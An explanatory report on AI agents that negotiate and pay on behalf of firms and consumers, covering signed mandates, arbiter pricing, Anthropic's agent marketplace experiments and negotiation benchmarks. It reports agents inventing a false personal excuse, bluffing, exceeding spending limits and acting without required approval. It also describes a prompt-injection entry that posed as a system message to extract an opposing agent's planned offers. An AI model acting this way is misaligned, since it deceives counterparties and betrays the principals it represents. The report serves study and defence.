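Ordinary code has to make all these checks, even if the printer uses a language model to talk to customers. A faulty agent might still try to place the same order with all three printers. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again without a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The credential provider sees each payment request, so it is well placed to catch an agent that breaks this rule.

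If the printer or the credential provider can't match the order to the limits, it can send back an error to get the finance manager's approval of the final version before the money moves. According to the documentation, sellers are expected to do this when a request isn't for a specific catalogue item, such as a newly designed carton that has no catalogue number yet. Her bank can also ask her to confirm the payment, as it might with an ordinary card purchase.

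The receipts and mandates form the record. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how to check them in a dispute, by recomputing the hash of the checkout and matching each receipt to its mandate. If the printer delivers 80,000 cartons and claims that the firm ordered no more, the signed checkout contradicts that claim. The record is weaker evidence of what the finance manager agreed to, because AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign in her place. The signature then shows only that the provider vouches for her consent. Whether a mandate legally binds the firm is a separate question.

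AP2 was designed for shopping, and its examples are shoes and concert tickets. Its first version supports credit and debit cards, with bank transfers planned. It has no method yet for passing a mandate from one agent to another. If the food firm's agent handed the purchase to a specialist packaging agent, they would need another way to prove that the specialist was acting for the firm.

### Letting fixed code set the price

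The two agents reached 27 cents by talking. When agents talk, they can raise something that nobody thought to put on a form, such as a damp warehouse. But a language model may give away its principal's limit, accept a poor price or promise more than it is allowed to. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the technology services company Cognizant, has built a demonstration in which agents do the talking and a program with fixed rules, which he calls an arbiter, sets the price.

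Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) uses a holiday booking to show how an arbiter can settle a price between a buyer and sellers. The buyer's side records what he wants and the most he will pay. His agents can ask travel companies about prices, but the answers are not binding. When an agent asks the arbiter to open a negotiation, each seller's software submits a sealed bid with the lowest price the seller will take. No language model chooses either side's limit, and neither side sees the other's. The arbiter returns either a price or a message that no agreement is possible. The buyer then approves an offer in a separate step before any money moves.

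Suppose the package has a list price of $1,050. The seller's floor, *S*, is $910, and the buyer's ceiling is $1,000. The arbiter sets an upper bound, *U*, at the ceiling or the list price, whichever is lower, which here is $1,000. If *S* is above *U*, there is no deal. Otherwise the arbiter chooses the price *p* that makes this product as large as possible:

(*U* − *p*) × (*p* − *S*)

The first bracket is the buyer's gain and the second is the seller's. At $940 the buyer gains $60 and the seller $30, so the product is 1,800. At $955 each gains $45, and the product rises to 2,025. No other price gives a larger product, because the two gains always add up to $90, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The price is therefore the midpoint, (*U* + *S*) / 2, which the arbiter rounds down to the cent.

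This rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 listed four conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet:

- The parties leave no joint gain unclaimed.
- If their positions are the same, they gain equally.
- The result doesn't depend on the units in which either party's satisfaction is measured.
- Removing options that they would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the result.

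Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. Under that rule, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, measuring each gain against what that party would have without a deal. Economists call this deal the Nash bargaining solution.

Nash's rule splits the money equally here because Cognizant assumes that every dollar matters equally to both sides. If the buyer is instead cautious, and his satisfaction grows only with the square root of the money he saves, the rule gives him $30 of the $90 and sets the price at $970. This is a worse deal than he would get if he were less anxious to secure it.

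Using the list price also requires an assumption. Even if the buyer would pay up to $1,200, the arbiter works from the list price of $1,050 and sets the price at $980. This is still Nash's solution if the buyer could get the same package elsewhere for $1,050, because his gain from the deal is then only what he saves against that price.

### What the arbiter leaves open

If both sides of the carton order entered their true limits, 30 and 24 cents, the arbiter would set the price at 27. If the firm entered 28 instead, the price would fall to 26 and the firm would save $1,000. The printer has the same reason to overstate its floor, and if both exaggerate too much, there is no deal. Cognizant keeps the agents from choosing the numbers, but the firms that supply the numbers can still exaggerate, and Hodjat acknowledges that his system has no safeguard against this. Myerson and Satterthwaite's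 proof implies that a different formula would not fix the problem.

Each side can also work out the other's limit from the agreed price. A buyer who entered a ceiling of $1,000 and got a price of $955 can double the price and subtract the ceiling to find the seller's floor of $910. The seller can find the buyer's ceiling in the same way. Cognizant acknowledges that prices can leak information, and in its *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), Hodjat describes a hotel version that restricts repeated bids for the same booking, so that an agent can't keep changing its offer to find the floor. Both sides can still do the calculation after a deal. That may not matter for one holiday, but if a food firm orders cartons every month, its supplier would know the ceiling from the first order when they negotiate the second.

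The arbiter sets only the price and can't suggest changes to other terms. In the earlier example, delivery three weeks later saved the printer 2 cents a carton and cost the firm half a cent. With the original date, each side gains 3 cents a carton. With the later date, the limits become 29.5 and 22 cents, the price becomes 25.75 cents, and each side gains 3.75 cents. Both would prefer the later date, but someone has to think of it and ask for a second calculation. The agents can find better terms like this by talking before the arbiter calculates a price.

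Both sides also have to trust whoever runs the arbiter. Hodjat expects outside companies to run arbiters and warns that an arbiter could become a bottleneck. The developers of UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, claim that signed mandates remove the need for middlemen who act as "trust referees". Signatures can replace a middleman who records what the parties agreed, but they can't by themselves find a price between two secret limits. A market that uses arbiters for this would therefore have a new kind of intermediary.

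Cognizant has published demonstrations rather than trials. In the hotel demonstration, a guest's agent gets one booking at an imaginary inn and is refused another. This shows that the code can run between two agents, but not that businesses would accept its prices.

### Valid signatures and bad deals

An order can pass every check even when the two firms mean different things by it. In the packaging trade, "coated board" often means board with a thin layer of clay for sharper printing, but the food firm wants a coating that keeps out damp. Both agents write "coated", the signatures are valid and the hash matches, but the cartons go soft in the warehouse. An item number helps only if both firms link it to the same specification.

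A related problem, according to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, is that rival payment protocols may express consent and spending limits differently in their mandates. A common standard could fix the meaning of a spending limit such as "at most $28,000", but it would not settle what a descriptive term such as "coated" means.

The protocols also don't establish that a claim is true. If the printer's Agent Card mentions a food-safety certificate, the card's signature proves only that the printer made the claim, so the food firm still has to ask the certifier. The certifier could sign the certificate digitally, which would rule out a forgery, but the firm would be relying on how carefully the certifier had inspected the plant.

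An agent may also make a deal that its principal didn't want. If an agent will buy in its user's absence, AP2 requires it to tell her what it thinks she wants before she signs. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works that out. Suppose a firm's buyer asks for "the same as last time", and the agent picks an order from before the recipe changed, with the old allergen list. The finance manager sees a familiar item, the usual quantity and a price within budget, so she signs. Every later check will pass, because the agent bought exactly what she authorised.

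## Can agents learn what people want and trade well for them?

The finance manager's order passed every check even though the agent had misread what the firm meant by "the same as last time". An agent that trades for someone has to learn what that person wants and then get it from other people's agents. Anthropic has tested both skills in two experiments with its own employees. In one, agents bought and sold the employees' belongings for money, and in the other they swapped books.

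### A marketplace with no humans in it

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) recruited 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office. In December 2025, the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The researchers turned the answers into standing instructions for each person's agent and gave every agent $100 to spend. Each volunteer later received a gift card for $100 plus whatever their agent had earned, minus whatever it had spent.

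The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary sentences, without a protocol for offers. Nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents never asked the people they represented to approve a deal. Anthropic said it doesn't think anyone should deploy agents this way outside an experiment.

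The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, totaling just over $4,000. The volunteers then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they had volunteered, worked for the company that makes Claude and were spending its money, so their answers are a poor guide to what other people would pay.

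The agents also made up facts. One volunteer offered a colleague a free day with her dog, and while the two agents were arranging it, one apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. The outing went ahead and the false excuse did no harm, but it would have mattered if the agent had made up a repair history for a bicycle.

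### The same bicycle, sold twice

The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and interviews. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. People carried out only the deals from one of these runs. In the other two runs, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Opus or one that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The volunteers didn't know about this comparison.

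When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents used Opus. The two groups of deals involved different goods, so we can't tell from these averages how much the model mattered. The Opus agents that sold to Haiku agents may have had more valuable goods.

Comparing the same item across runs removes this problem. A folding bicycle that needed repair had the same owner and instructions in every run. An Opus agent sold it for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. The Opus agent asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while the Haiku agent asked for $40 and a buyer negotiated the price down.

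These are striking cases, so Anthropic also compared prices for all 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average. Some of that gap could have come from the buyers' models, since a seller may do better against Haiku than against Opus. A second estimate used all 782 deals from the four runs, compared prices for the same item across runs, and accounted for both the seller's and the buyer's model. By this estimate, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more per item than those using Haiku, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12.

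| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The results for the number of deals and for prices meet that threshold, but the other two don't. The average volunteer made nearly three sales and three purchases in each run, so the price advantage was worth between $14 and $15 a person.

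Because assignment was random, the gap in the number of deals can be attributed to the model. The price estimates are a little less secure because they cover only items that sold, and agents weren't randomly paired. Anthropic points out that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates overstate how much better they bargained. The owner of the bicycle wouldn't care whether her agent bargained better or found a keener buyer. The comparison also leaves out any advantage a stronger model might have as an interviewer, because all four runs used the same interview with each person.

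Every extra dollar for a seller is a dollar less for a buyer, so the price advantage would disappear if everyone had Opus. It also isn't clear that better agents increased trade. The real run, with Opus on every side, produced 186 deals. The other three runs, one of which was also all Opus, averaged 199. Some of the extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed runs may have been deals that Haiku users lost.

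### Did anyone notice?

After the trading, the researchers showed the volunteers their results from all four runs, without saying which run was real or how the runs differed. Of the 69 volunteers, 61 began a survey and 52 finished it. Respondents rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

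Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings only weakly support this, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions can average out to 4, the middle of the scale. If 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller, an Opus agent that overcharges as a seller lowers the average, and one that underpays as a buyer raises it.

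The volunteers' rankings of their four sets of deals avoid this problem. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, and at least 20 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Satisfaction ratings were also slightly higher for Opus, but they are too imprecise to rule out either no difference or a difference of half a point. Some people may have noticed that they did worse with Haiku, but a survey this small could easily have failed to detect it.

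The volunteers would have had less chance of noticing in an ordinary market, where a seller sees only one outcome instead of the four they could compare. Suppose a woman would accept $30 for her bicycle and her Haiku agent sells it for $38. She sees a gain of $8 and is content. She would have to see the deal that the Opus agent made to know that she had missed another $27. She could look up what similar bicycles sell for, but that kind of comparison is harder with an unusual object, and harder still with a job offer.

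### Asking for a tougher agent

Someone who can't get a better model might try giving better instructions. One volunteer told his agent to negotiate hard and start with very low offers, while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. The researchers had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

The aggressive sellers got about $6 more for each item they sold, but their asking prices were about $26 higher. Adjusting for asking prices shrank the difference to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell an item. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be chance.

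The volunteers chose these instructions themselves, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of models. People who ask for a tough agent may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as in what they own. The agents didn't ignore their instructions, though. One volunteer asked his to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character while it bargained for the folding bicycle.

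Other research suggests that a principal can make more difference. A 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's demographic characteristics and how they wrote prompts affected how well their agents performed, and Anthropic acknowledges some tension between that finding and its own. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites the same study as evidence that results still vary substantially between principals after they delegate. Anthropic's finding and the study's may be compatible. Most of the aggressive sellers' extra $6 came from the prices they had set, so people may influence a deal more through the numbers they give an agent than through the tone they ask it to take.

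### Swapping books

The second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), came out in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and made deals on a trading floor. The aim was for everyone to get a summer book they would enjoy.

The employees also ranked ten books themselves, so that the researchers could compare each person's ranking with their agent's. The agent and the employee ranked the same book higher in 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs. Random guessing would match the employee on 22 or 23.

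Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is still a weak basis for trading without supervision. If an agent makes 100 swaps, each for a book it ranks higher, and the swaps resemble the pairs in the test, the reader will prefer the new book in about 61 of them and the old one in the other 39. Some of these mistakes do little harm, such as confusing her ninth choice with her tenth, and an agent may be better at telling a book she would love from one she would hate.

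With both rankings, researchers can tell whether an agent misunderstood its principal or traded badly. Suppose Maya brings a cookbook. She ranks a history of whaling first, a detective story second and her cookbook last. After their chat, her agent wrongly ranks the detective story first and the whaling book second. If it turns down the whaling book and waits for the detective story, it trades well by its own ranking, but Maya gets her second choice because the agent lacked information about what she wanted. If someone offers the detective story and the agent keeps the cookbook, it has traded badly even by its own ranking.

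The same method works for a whole market. Someone with both people's own rankings and their agents' guesses can work out the best distribution of the books under each, then see how far the actual trades fell short. Running the market again with people's own rankings in place of the guesses would show more directly how much the missing information worsened the trades. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented.

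The researchers then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to the French technology site Clubic, which puts the number of participants at 201, they told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also try to make sure that everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher. Agents using Opus scored 0.12 higher than agents using Haiku, a difference six times as large. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, describes the scale as running from 0 to 1.

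This is better evidence about instructions than the first experiment provided, because the researchers chose which instructions each agent got. The agents clearly responded to them. But if agents seldom accept a worse book, accepting one twice as often may barely change the average.

Clubic reports that the researchers calculated these scores from Claude's ranking of the books. The 0.12 therefore measures how much better Opus was at getting the books Claude had ranked highly for each reader. The readers probably gained less than that, since the rankings were often wrong. When a ranking is wrong, better trading may only make the agent more likely to get the reader the wrong book.

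### The second snowboard

In the first experiment, one volunteer's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had worked out his taste very accurately, but a second identical snowboard is worth much less to someone than the first, and a description of his taste wouldn't include that.

People leave much unsaid in a short interview, such as what they already own, because they don't expect it to matter. A friend looking for a snowboard for the volunteer would probably have sent a photograph before paying, and the volunteer would have told him not to buy it. An agent that never checks back misses these corrections, so its principal has to think of every exception in advance.

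An agent can't observe preferences directly, so it has to infer them from the user's instructions, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic details, as *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out. The paper also reviews attempts to make models act as a particular kind of person. The models didn't always stay in character, sometimes fell back on stereotypes and struggled most with uncommon preferences. An agent that fills the gaps in an interview with what similar people usually want may therefore serve someone with ordinary tastes quite well but someone with unusual tastes badly.

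*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares two ways for people to convey their preferences about risky choices to an agent: written instructions and their own past choices. Instructions can in principle be as exact as a person likes, but people may struggle to put their preferences into words. Past choices avoid that difficulty, but a few choices will be consistent with many different preferences. For example, someone who has bought three detective stories may love them or may have bought them as gifts.

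An agent can learn more from a few choices by treating everyone's taste as a mixture of the same basic patterns. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* describes a method called LoRe that does this. LoRe only has to estimate how much of each pattern a person has, which takes fewer examples than learning that person's taste from scratch. It will probably work less well for people whose taste doesn't fit any mixture of the patterns.

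Better information doesn't always lead to better deals. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested agents in negotiations over several terms at once and told some of them what the other side wanted. The informed agents often identified the other side's priorities early and correctly, but this didn't reliably give them an advantage. They also had to decide which terms to hold firm on, which to concede and what to demand in return.

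This information was about the other side, while the agents in the book market lacked information about their own principals. The finding is still a reason not to generalise too far from books. An agent that knows which of two books its principal prefers can easily tell which one to accept. But a supplier's agent may know that the food firm needs its cartons early and still fail to ask for a higher price in return. In deals like that, poor trading could account for more of the loss than it did in the book market.

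Asking the principal more questions would help, but each question takes time the agent was supposed to save. Clubic, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate, including when an agent should check with its user.

### Who gets the better agent

Both experiments involved one company's employees, inexpensive goods and a single family of models. The company sells those models, and its finding that the more powerful model gets better deals gives people a reason to pay for it. The 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues offers some outside support, since it reached what Anthropic describes as similar conclusions about model size and negotiating ability.

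The size of the gap may already be out of date, because several Claude models are newer than the Opus 4.5 used in the first experiment (thezvi, *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*). If the cheapest models can now handle a simple sale, having the best one may matter less. It could matter more in a harder negotiation, and $15 on a few household goods is weak evidence of what a weak agent would cost someone negotiating a salary.

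Companies already charge more for some agents. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its personal agents, called dots, only to ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium subscribers, while Meta charges people who use its Muse agent beyond a free allowance. If this continues, Krier's point that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's may not apply to agents. Michelle Vaccaro, who studies negotiation at Harvard Business School, told the *Financial Times* that agents could help people who have never had the time or money for a negotiator. She also warned that agents could widen inequalities if the richest people get the best ones first.

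Rules partly protect clients who can't judge the work of their human representatives. Realtid reports that the researchers who ran the book experiment compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass a licensing exam. The researchers suggested that agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

Someone could certify how well an agent trades by running different agents on the same goods, as the company did with the bicycle, and publishing the results. To test whether an agent understands what a person wants, the two could each rank the same five listings before any trading and discuss the pairs they ordered differently, which could take a minute or two. That would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard if the snowboard had been one of the five listings.

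## How well do agents bargain for firms, and how can they be exploited?

Firms accept many quotes without haggling because a buyer's time would cost more than haggling would save. Suppose the food firm spends $10,000 a year on labels from a small printer. Bargaining might save 3%, or $300, but if it takes the buyer eight hours at $50 an hour, it costs $400. If an agent could do the same work for $5, the firm would gain $295. A large company may have thousands of small contracts like this, and purchasing managers call the money spent on them tail spend.

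Walmart automated this kind of negotiation early. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues described its system in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it predates most of today's agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* says that Walmart now uses language-model agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that three other vendors, Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit, manage negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) also lists Maersk and Vodafone as users.

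The first of these accounts relies on the vendors' own websites, and neither gives a figure for the buyers' savings. It would also matter whether the savings came from better deals or from suppliers' profits. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment because they set both sides' costs.

### A supply contract with a secret

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by two researchers at the University of Connecticut, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Their contract sets the number of units and the total payment. The buyer knows whether customers will want about 40 units or about 80, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and if they don't agree, both get nothing.

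The size of the order determines how much profit there is to share, and the payment only divides it between the two sides. If demand is low, the best order is 40 units, which gives an expected joint profit of about $960. An order of 60 units reduces this to about $600, because most of the extra units won't sell.

The researchers also discounted profits from later agreements. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of $1,000 is worth $900 if the agents agree one round later and $810 if two rounds later. A side that loses less by waiting is more patient and should be able to hold out for a larger share.

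A buyer expecting high demand may gain by pretending that demand is low. Suppose the buyer is so impatient that it can expect only 13% of the joint profit. With high demand, the joint profit is about $2,160, so an honest buyer gets about $280. If the buyer convinces the seller that demand is low, it can order 40 units for about $2,035. At that price, a buyer who really had low demand would keep 13% of a $960 joint profit, or about $125. The lying buyer will sell the 40 units for $2,400 and keep about $365. If the two sides split profits equally, the same lie would earn the buyer $720 instead of $1,080, so lying is profitable only when the buyer is in a weak position.

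The researchers compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's plan is its best response to the other's and each side draws sensible conclusions from the other's offers. For example, the seller can open with terms that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is low, and they agree in the next round. If the buyer makes the first offer, it can reveal its demand through that offer, and they agree at once. In this equilibrium, agreement takes an average of 1.25 rounds across the experiment's conditions.

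### Where the value went

In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint profit, before counting delay. Most of the shortfall came from poor terms, such as the wrong quantity. About a quarter came from failed negotiations, and an eighth from contracts that lost money for one side.

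The agents took almost three rounds on average. After the researchers subtracted the cost of delay, the agents kept 66% of the possible profit, compared with 96% in the equilibrium. The researchers call this measure a stress test because a round between two agents takes seconds. For a firm whose agents finish within minutes, the share before subtracting that cost, 95.4%, is probably the better guide. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest but captured more of the possible profit before the cost of delay, 98.9% compared with 91.0%.

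Agents also bluffed. High-demand buyers pretended to have low demand much more often than low-demand buyers pretended to have high demand. But the agents bluffed least when the buyer was impatient, which is when bluffing is most profitable.

In the most serious failures, agents accepted contracts that lost money for their own side, although all of them had instructions to reject such contracts. The strongest model from each company never did so, while the middle models did so in 0.6% of negotiations and the weakest in 19.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so most often, in 36.2% of its negotiations.

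Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers, perhaps because their calculation is harder. A seller only has to multiply the number of units by $30, while a buyer has to estimate how many it will sell. If a low-demand buyer pays $2,600 for 60 units, it can expect to sell about 40 for $2,400 and lose $200. The two models responsible for nearly all these contracts don't reason through a problem before answering. They are also the oldest of the nine, so the study doesn't show whether their lack of reasoning or their age explains the mistakes.

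An agent may even break a simple spending limit. *The Automated but Risky Game*, the 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues that linked model size to negotiating ability, examined such failures in consumer sales. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought it. In retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if the two agents had been evenly matched. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but a firm that chooses the cheapest model for thousands of small contracts could still face them.

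### Who gets the larger share

When both agents used models from the same company, the stronger one tended to do better, as it did in Anthropic's office marketplace. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when they switched roles.

The role also mattered when models from different companies bargained with each other. When buying from Google's Gemini-3-Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 61% of the joint profit and GPT-5.2 got 43%. When selling to it, Qwen3-Max got 21% and GPT-5.2 got 46%. All three are their companies' strongest models in the experiment, so a firm can't choose a negotiator by general ability alone. On these results, it would do better to use Qwen3-Max for buying and GPT-5.2 for selling.

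In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, patience explains about 14% of the variation in how agents divided the profit, more than any other factor tested. The paper puts the figure at 90%, but that is patience's share of the variation explained by the experiment's main factors, which together explain only about 15% of the total.

A firm in a hurry can still tell its agent to act patiently, and the paper calls this a free choice. But the researchers told both agents exactly how patient each side was. A real supplier's agent would have to infer the firm's patience from its offers, and might not believe a claim that the firm can wait.

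The agents also split the profit more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. Buyers got 40% of the profit instead of the predicted 13% when they were much less patient than sellers, and 71% instead of 91% when they were much more patient. If agents behave this way outside the experiment, a firm in a weak bargaining position has more to gain from a negotiation between agents than a firm in a strong one.

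Human negotiators don't bargain as equilibrium theory predicts either. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students on cases from an MBA negotiation course. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and programs built for the task in the same bargaining games. Groups of people and groups of language models achieved similar total gains. The purpose-built programs gained the most by making aggressive proposals, although the other players often rejected them. These studies make it plausible that an agent could replace a competent human in a well-defined negotiation, but business students working on course cases don't have a purchasing manager's knowledge of suppliers.

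### Does it help to be nice to a machine?

A firm also has to decide how its agent should behave. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied this through a competition in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and held more than 180,000 negotiations.

In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the price of a used chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job. Each agent met every other agent in both roles. The chair sale involved only price, but in the other two, each side could trade a term it cared less about for one it cared more about. The researchers scored each agent on what it won for itself, what the two sides gained together, the impression it left on the other agent, and how many messages it needed.

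A separate model rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. Warmer agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but in the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than colder agents.

Suppose a warm agent makes a deal 95% of the time and earns 2,000 points from each one, while a cold agent earns 2,100 points per deal but makes one only 80% of the time. If a failed negotiation is worth 500 points, as it was in the competition, the warm agent averages 1,925 points per negotiation and the cold agent averages 1,780.

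Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal. In the chair sale, they also won more money on average, even counting the negotiations that failed. An entry called "Therapist 2.0" combined the two styles and did well on both. It was told to build rapport, then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. "The Art of the Deal", which was told that only winning mattered, often drove the other agent away and so struggled to win much for itself.

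The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, so the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. The finding may also apply less to procurement, because warmth helped by preventing failed negotiations, and the agents bargaining over supply contracts rarely failed to agree. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A small supplier that depends on Walmart for most of its sales will probably keep negotiating however coldly Walmart's agent writes.

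The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its goals, the importance of each term and when to walk away before it made an offer, and it hid this reasoning from the other agent. It earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations and left the second-best impression of any agent. A human buyer could prepare the same way but probably would not do so before each of several hundred negotiations.

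### Tricking an agent into revealing its limit

Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection. It sent the other agent a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The message asked for the offers the agent planned to make, from first to last, and falsely promised that the other side wouldn't see the answer. If the agent later offered anything worse than the best offer it had revealed, "Inject+Voss" replied with a question from the negotiation expert Chris Voss, "How am I supposed to do that?"

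Suppose this trick works and the printer's agent reveals that it plans to ask for 29 cents a carton, then 27, then 24. The food firm's agent can then refuse any price above 24 cents, because the printer will go that low.

Taivo Pungas, who wrote the entry, is an executive at Pactum, whose agents Walmart uses. He says in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that the entry won the prize for the most value claimed. But it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall standing. Agents in the competition didn't build relationships over repeated deals, but a firm that treats a regular supplier this way risks losing that supplier when the supplier finds out.

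The trick exploits two separate weaknesses. An agent may reveal its principal's secrets, and it may treat the other side's text as an instruction. A human negotiator can easily distinguish his boss's note from a supplier's letter, but a language model receives both as text and may ignore labels that mark who wrote each one. Walsh adds that these models are designed to follow instructions, so they may comply with a request that a person would recognise as inappropriate.

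An agent can reveal a secret without being tricked. A buyer's agent may write "we can't go above 30 cents" to sound firm, and so disclose its price limit. An injected instruction can also do harm without revealing a price, for example by getting the agent to accept a bad offer or send someone's identity details.

### What a leak costs

Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) measured both weaknesses with a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. It has 1,764 scenarios, including refunds, hospital bills and private sales, in which an agent acts for a simulated principal. The agent knows the principal's limit and some private facts, and must ask before taking certain steps. The test repeats each situation with the other side using seven different tactics, including false urgency, requests for private information and prompt injection.

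The other side follows fixed rules. If the agent reveals the principal's limit, the other side offers that amount and won't improve on it. If the agent reveals a weakness, such as a deadline, the other side holds back at least half of what the principal could have gained above the limit.

Liu first ran a careful program with no language model, which obtained 70% of the gain available above the principal's limit. When Liu added one sentence revealing that limit, the gain fell to zero. Suppose a tenant will accept no less than $400 of her deposit back and could get at most $600. At that rate, the careful program would get her $540, but only $400 if it revealed her limit. Real opponents may be less ruthless. Liu notes that the test's rules are deliberately harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know.

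Liu then tested 17 models whose developers have released them for others to run. The results varied widely:

| What the agent did | Range across models |
|---|---|
| Revealed the principal's limit | 2–80% of episodes |
| Agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval | 2–23% of episodes |
| Followed an injected instruction | 5–57% of episodes that contained one |
| Got the right outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality | 6–75% of episodes |

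At least one breach occurred in 48% of the agreements the models reached. A firm that measures only how often its agent closes a deal would count these as successes. In some scenarios, the principal tightened the limit partway through, so an agent could fail by accepting an offer that would have been acceptable two messages earlier.

The test probably overstates the failures of the best current agents. It included no models that companies offer only as a paid service, and it ran the others without extended reasoning where possible. In the supply-contract experiment, nearly all the loss-making contracts came from models without such reasoning. But the test is easier than real life in one respect, because the simulated principal answers at once and asking for consent takes only one turn. A real finance manager may be in a meeting when the agent needs an answer.

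### What the defences cost

An agent can't reveal a limit it hasn't been given. The food firm could tell its agent to aim for 26 cents a carton and keep the true limit of 30 cents in a separate program, which accepts or rejects the final price. But the agent may then walk away from a good deal. If the printer won't go below 27 cents, an agent that insists on 26 loses the firm a saving of 3 cents a carton.

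The agent could instead submit each offer to the program and see whether it passes. But if the printer's agent can keep trying prices, it may learn that the program accepts 30 cents and rejects 31. Cognizant's arbiter limits repeated bids for the same reason. The firm could also keep its deadline secret from the agent, but then the agent would have no reason to pay a little more for early delivery.

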